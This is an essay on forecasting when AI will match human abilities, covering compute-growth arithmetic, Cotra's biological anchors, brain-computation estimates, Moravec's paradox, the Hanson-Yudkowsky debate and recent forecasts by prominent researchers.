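Suppose the computing that developers can afford for one training run grows by a factor of 10^g a year. If an ability needs 10^d times as much as they can afford now, they will be able to afford it in d/g years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, so g is about 0.7. For an ability that needs 1,000 times as much computing as today's largest training run, d is 3, and developers will be able to afford it in 3/0.7, or about 4.3, years.

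AI can match people at everything only once developers have enough compute for the most demanding ability. Suppose they already have enough for grammar, that reliably judging what other people believe takes 100 times as much, and that full manual dexterity takes a million times as much. If available compute grows about 100-fold every three years, the second ability arrives in about three years and the third in about nine. Full parity therefore also takes about nine years, even if grammar comes to need less compute.

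Full parity can also be much less likely by a given year than forecasts for single abilities suggest. If there are 20 hard abilities, and each has a 90% chance of arriving by 2032, the chance that all 20 arrive by then is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. This assumes the abilities arrive independently. The chance would be higher if one advance could bring several at once.

Growth in training compute could slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI found that run length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop lengthening, fivefold annual growth will fall to 3.6-fold unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

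The leading companies have also been expanding faster than the world's supply of chips. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI points out that once a few companies hold a much larger share of the total, their growth will depend on how fast the total grows. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing only 2.5 times a year.

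Better algorithms work in the opposite direction, because they get more out of each operation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites estimates, based on Epoch AI's data, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that "effective" computing, which counts both improvements, grows 10.7-fold. The choice of growth rate makes a large difference to the wait:

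| Extra cost of the ability | 2.5-fold growth a year | 5-fold | 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 times | 7.5 years | 4.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 million times | 15 years | 8.6 years | 5.8 years |
| 10 billion times | 25 years | 14 years | 9.7 years |

Universality guarantees only that d is finite. For a blind search for a 1,000-bit program, d is about 300. At fivefold growth a year, that would take 430 years, and long before then the computers would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. The model also assumes that only computing power is missing, but cheaper chips may not help if nobody has the examples needed to learn an ability.

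### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), from the funder Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate how much computing it would take to train "transformative AI" with the methods of 2020. Cotra defined this as a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since nobody had built one, she used the human brain as a guide in several ways.

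The lifetime anchor starts from the amount of computation one brain performs while growing up. Cotra estimated that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is 10²⁴ operations over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. She expected engineers to need about 1,000 times as much computation, partly because GPT-3 had already needed about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had needed 10,000 lifetimes of experience to learn the video game StarCraft II.

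Her neural network anchors, on which she relied most, assume a model that performs about ten times as many operations a second as a brain and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The cost of training it is then roughly:

operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This takes almost no time if the task is predicting the next word, but may take years if the task is running a company. With one example per parameter and a horizon of one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or 3 × 10³⁰ operations. With a horizon of a year, it takes about 10³⁸. Cotra considered horizons from a second to several years plausible, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

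The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Its rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains, and engineers might do the same. Cotra doubted this. A mouse's genome is about as long as a person's, so by the same reasoning, training a mouse-sized model that could pick up new video games quickly should have cost only about $2.25 million. Researchers had tried to build such models without success.

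The evolution anchor counts all the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any time, and that the average one computed about as much as a tiny worm. This looks like a generous upper limit, but it leaves out the computing needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in. It also assumes that evolution on Earth wasn't exceptionally lucky, which selection effects make hard to check.

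The table gives Cotra's median for each anchor and the weight she placed on it. The last column shows roughly when developers would reach that median. The calculation starts from Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 in 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, that is equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods. The calculation then assumes 10.7-fold growth per year.

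| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | before 2025 |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 15% | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2030 |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2031 |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 20% | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2037 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all these figures are much too low. The dates also depend heavily on continued growth. At 2.5-fold growth, with no further gains from algorithms, developers wouldn't reach the evolution anchor until about 2055.

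Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050, with about an 8% chance of it arriving before 2030. That forecast now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed, fairly easy standard fell 44-fold in seven years. She lowered that rate to be cautious, and said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Progress on the hardest tasks turned out to be much faster.

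In the cost-and-growth model, the forecast depends heavily on how fast effective computing grows. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020, which is 11.5 powers of ten below the middle neural network anchor. Crossing that gap takes about 21 years if effective computing grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra expected, and about 11 years if it grows 10.7-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the newer growth figures into the researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

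Critics had anticipated some of this. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's complicated-looking model depended on one or two numbers, and that she had spent her time on the wrong ones. He thought the crucial assumption was that chips would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned algorithms only briefly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors altogether and expected someone to discover a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. As of 2026, Astral Codex Ten sees no such discovery, though it agrees with Yudkowsky that 2050 was too late.

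Astral Codex Ten finds a horizon of hours to days the most plausible, since people can split most long projects into shorter tasks, and reports that dropping all the other anchors would barely change the forecast. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits rather than pick a year. That is the better use for it, because an estimate spread over 13 powers of ten can't identify a year but does make it hard to be confident that human-level AI is centuries away.

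### Does brain-scale computing bring human abilities?

Cannell thinks the lifetime anchor, which Cotra trusted least, is close to the truth. In 2022 he proposed that the abilities of a well-designed learner, biological or artificial, depend mostly on the total computation used to train it. He put this at about 10¹⁷ operations for a honey bee's brain, 2 × 10²² for a raven's and 10²⁵ for a person's, of which the language areas account for 10²⁴. By these estimates, GPT-3's training, at 3 × 10²³ operations, was close to that of the language areas and far below that of the whole brain. He gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

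He later said the greatest validation of his theory was that AI systems began to match people once their training reached a similar scale. He thought GPT-4 was at least as capable as the brain's language areas alone, though weak at planning and movement.

Models became fluent at roughly the scale Cannell had calculated for language, and a forecaster who believed him in 2022 would have been much less surprised by the next four years than one whose forecast was 2050. But comparing AI systems with brains is imprecise, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by far more than a factor of ten and somebody has to judge which animal a system resembles. Cannell placed a network that plays Minecraft somewhere between a cat and a raven. Readers objected that a cat can learn tricks from a trainer, whereas the network could only play Minecraft.

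A more serious problem is that training runs have passed Cannell's figure for the whole brain without producing everything a brain does. Grok 4 used 50 times as much. Cannell had allowed for this by saying that software would lag behind hardware, and that robots face extra constraints on speed and power. Those explanations are reasonable, but they make reaching brain scale at best a necessary condition for human abilities, so it can't be used to predict when they will arrive.

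Tim Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, reached the opposite conclusion in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015) because he estimated that the brain performs much more computation. He compared a single neuron to a small convolutional network, because the branches that receive its signals filter and combine them before the neuron fires. He counted all those filters and arrived at about 10²¹ operations per second for the whole brain, a million times Cotra's figure. He considered this a minimum because it left out many chemical and genetic processes.

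The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 0.58 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on practical work, so it needed 21 doublings to catch up. The date depended on how long each doubling took:

- At the pace of Moore's law, the historical trend in chips, it would be 2037.
- At the average pace of the previous 60 years, one doubling every 1.8 years, it would be 2053.
- At one doubling every three years, because connections between chips improve slowly, it would be 2078.

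Dettmers thought that even a date after 2100 might be roughly right. He also rejected as arrogant the idea that better algorithms could let engineers use less computing than the brain, since evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years making brains efficient and nobody understood how they learn.

A reader of the post raised a physical reason to doubt his figure. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, or six or seven for each of Dettmers's operations. Ordinary computer arithmetic handles several times as many bits per operation. For his figure to be right, the brain would have to work very close to the physical limit, even though neurons spend most of their energy pumping charged particles.

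Even if Dettmers's count of the brain's operations is right, matching human abilities may not take that many. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computing than adding the numbers directly. LeCun had made this argument with aeroplanes, which fly without copying the details of a bird's wing. Dettmers agreed that engineers needn't copy every detail, but asked where to draw the line. Later results partly answer that question. At 10²¹ operations a second, a brain performs 10³⁰ operations in 32 years, 2,000 times as many as Grok 4's training used. Models trained with fewer than 10³⁰ operations have already matched people at grammar and surpassed them at some mathematics, so those abilities don't require that many.

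### Moravec's paradox

Dettmers might reply that mathematics was never the hard part. He estimates that almost all of the brain's computing takes place in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, and AI still lags furthest behind humans in movement.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in 1988. Computers could already play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, but nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that people misjudge difficulty because they notice only conscious effort. Seeing and walking feel easy because evolution has refined the machinery for them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is a recent ability that feels hard because our brains do it rather badly.

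In 2025 the researcher Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, used the paradox to argue for longer timelines. If evolution has had little time to improve an ability, people are probably far from the best possible performance, and a machine can overtake them with little computing. If an ability has been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, the brain is probably very efficient at it, and matching it may take much more computing. On this view, AI will match evolutionarily recent abilities first, and its successes at mathematics and programming are a poor guide to how much computing the rest will take. Erdil's median estimate was about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, while many of his colleagues expected it within ten.

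Erdil thinks the model's d is small for the abilities that impress us and large for the ones we take for granted. The argument applies to office work as well as to robots, because office workers also use old abilities when they glance at a cluttered screen, notice that a colleague is annoyed, or keep pursuing a goal for months while circumstances change.

General learners have solved famous mathematical problems but still struggle with seeing and moving, which mostly fits Moravec's paradox. The age of an ability can't be the whole explanation, though. Recognising faces is far older than algebra, yet networks matched ordinary people at it in the 2010s, long before they could do research mathematics. Examples and feedback are plentiful for faces, text and proofs but scarce for movement, and this supply predicts much the same order of progress as Moravec's paradox.

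The two explanations imply different timelines. If movement is hard for robots because brains are efficient at it, only much more computing or better algorithms will help. If it is hard because records of movement are scarce, a few years of data from simulations and from robots at work could close much of the gap. Rapid improvement in robots without a matching increase in computing would be evidence for the second explanation.

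### Many tools or a few insights

The model uses a separate number for the resources each ability requires, but abilities may share most of those resources. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias.

Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence depends on a few deep insights about how to build a mind. His favourite evidence was the difference between people and chimpanzees. Their brains have the same basic design, and only a few million years of evolution separate them, yet people have been to the moon. A modest change in design apparently led to an enormous gap in ability. An AI project that found the right insights might then gain many abilities almost at once, use them to improve itself, and quickly pull far ahead of everyone else.

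Hanson thought that intelligence is mostly a large collection of tools, each useful for some range of tasks, and that most progress comes from many small improvements. People surpassed chimpanzees because they became better at learning from one another, which allowed useful tricks to accumulate over generations. If so, no single project can get far ahead, because it would have to build thousands of tools that the rest of the world is also building, sharing and selling. Abilities would then arrive one after another, leaving time to anticipate the later ones.

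Hanson also used the second view to estimate a date. He asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human level their own specialities had covered in the previous 20 years. A typical answer was 5 to 10%, which implied another two to four centuries at a constant rate. This estimate has held up much worse than Cotra's. It assumed the same amount of progress each year, but computing was growing exponentially, which can close even large gaps quickly.

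DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered Go in 2017 without learning from human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design could replace centuries of accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that one excellent tool for board games is little evidence of how many tools a general mind would need. Language models were a harder case for him, because one training procedure on one large body of text produced translation, programming, arithmetic and much else. This is what one would expect if most of the work of building one ability also helps build many others.

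But the way these models improved looks more like Hanson's world. Several companies have stayed close together, progress has followed the growth of computing fairly smoothly, and different abilities have arrived at different times. Change can still be abrupt within a single field. Mathematicians had little warning before AI resolved dozens of well-known problems in six months, while control of a humanoid body remained unreliable. A sudden advance in one ability is therefore weak evidence that the others are about to follow, unless that ability is AI research. A machine that could do AI research would raise the growth rate g and so make every remaining ability arrive sooner.

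### Current forecasts

Much of the disagreement among today's forecasters is about which ability will come last.

Hassabis emphasizes scientific creativity. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity. In January, he said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, which he defined as having all the cognitive abilities of people, including those of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He put AGI five to ten years away and thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning and long-term memory. By October he expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*, so he must have concluded that the missing pieces would be easier to develop than he had thought.

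Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, sets a lower bar. Legg defines "minimal AGI" as AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, so it wouldn't need to produce a new theory of gravity. In November 2026, Legg gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

Patel changed his mind the same month. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he had long regarded continual learning as a huge obstacle. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Moravec's paradox is a reason to be cautious about this inference, since mathematics is a recent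 human ability and its results are unusually easy to check. The inference is more convincing for AI research, where experiments also give measurable results, than for expertise in every field.

Erdil still has longer timelines. In a November 2026 debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

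Legg and Erdil could both be right, because full automation, unlike minimal AGI, includes the ability that takes AI longest to match. Suppose that minimal AGI arrives in 2028 and full automation in 2040. If compute grows fivefold a year, the last ability would take about 250 million times as much compute as minimal AGI. If growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, it would take only about 60,000 times as much. Someone who finds both ratios implausibly large should expect full automation sooner than Erdil does, or minimal AGI later than Legg does.

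LeCun thinks the industry is paying for the wrong kind of training. He told an audience at Davos that language models have succeeded "because language is easy", and that they will never reach human-level intelligence because they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. On this view, more text and more chips won't produce a domestic robot at any affordable price. He expects the next revolution to come from training models on video, and left Meta to found a company that does this. In the model's terms, he believes that d is enormous for training on text but manageable for training on video. Language models' partial success at controlling a simulated humanoid suggests that he underrates them, though their failures mean he may still be partly right.

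Deutsch accepts universality more completely than anyone else in this dispute, but he rejects forecasting AGI from computing power. In a 2012 essay he wrote that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades because nobody had a theory of how people create explanations. Programmers normally begin by specifying the output they want. This is simple for a program that converts temperatures, but nobody can list the acceptable explanations of dark matter without having already found them. He inferred that programmers must understand creativity before they can write an AGI.

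That doesn't follow, because a program can generate hypotheses and test them against existing data without a list of the right answers. Levin search does this, and the systems that have found new proofs do it much more efficiently. Deutsch could answer that a proof checker provides an exact standard of success, whereas a good explanation has to do more than fit the data. But the claim that there has been no progress at all has become very hard to defend.

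Deutsch also argued that a single idea might be enough, because people can create explanations and apes can't, so whatever makes the difference must fit into the small part of our DNA that apes don't share. That missing piece may be small, but it might work only in combination with everything that apes and people have in common. If Deutsch is right that the missing piece is an idea nobody has had yet, we can't use the growth of computing power to estimate when it will arrive, and building more data centres wouldn't shorten the wait.
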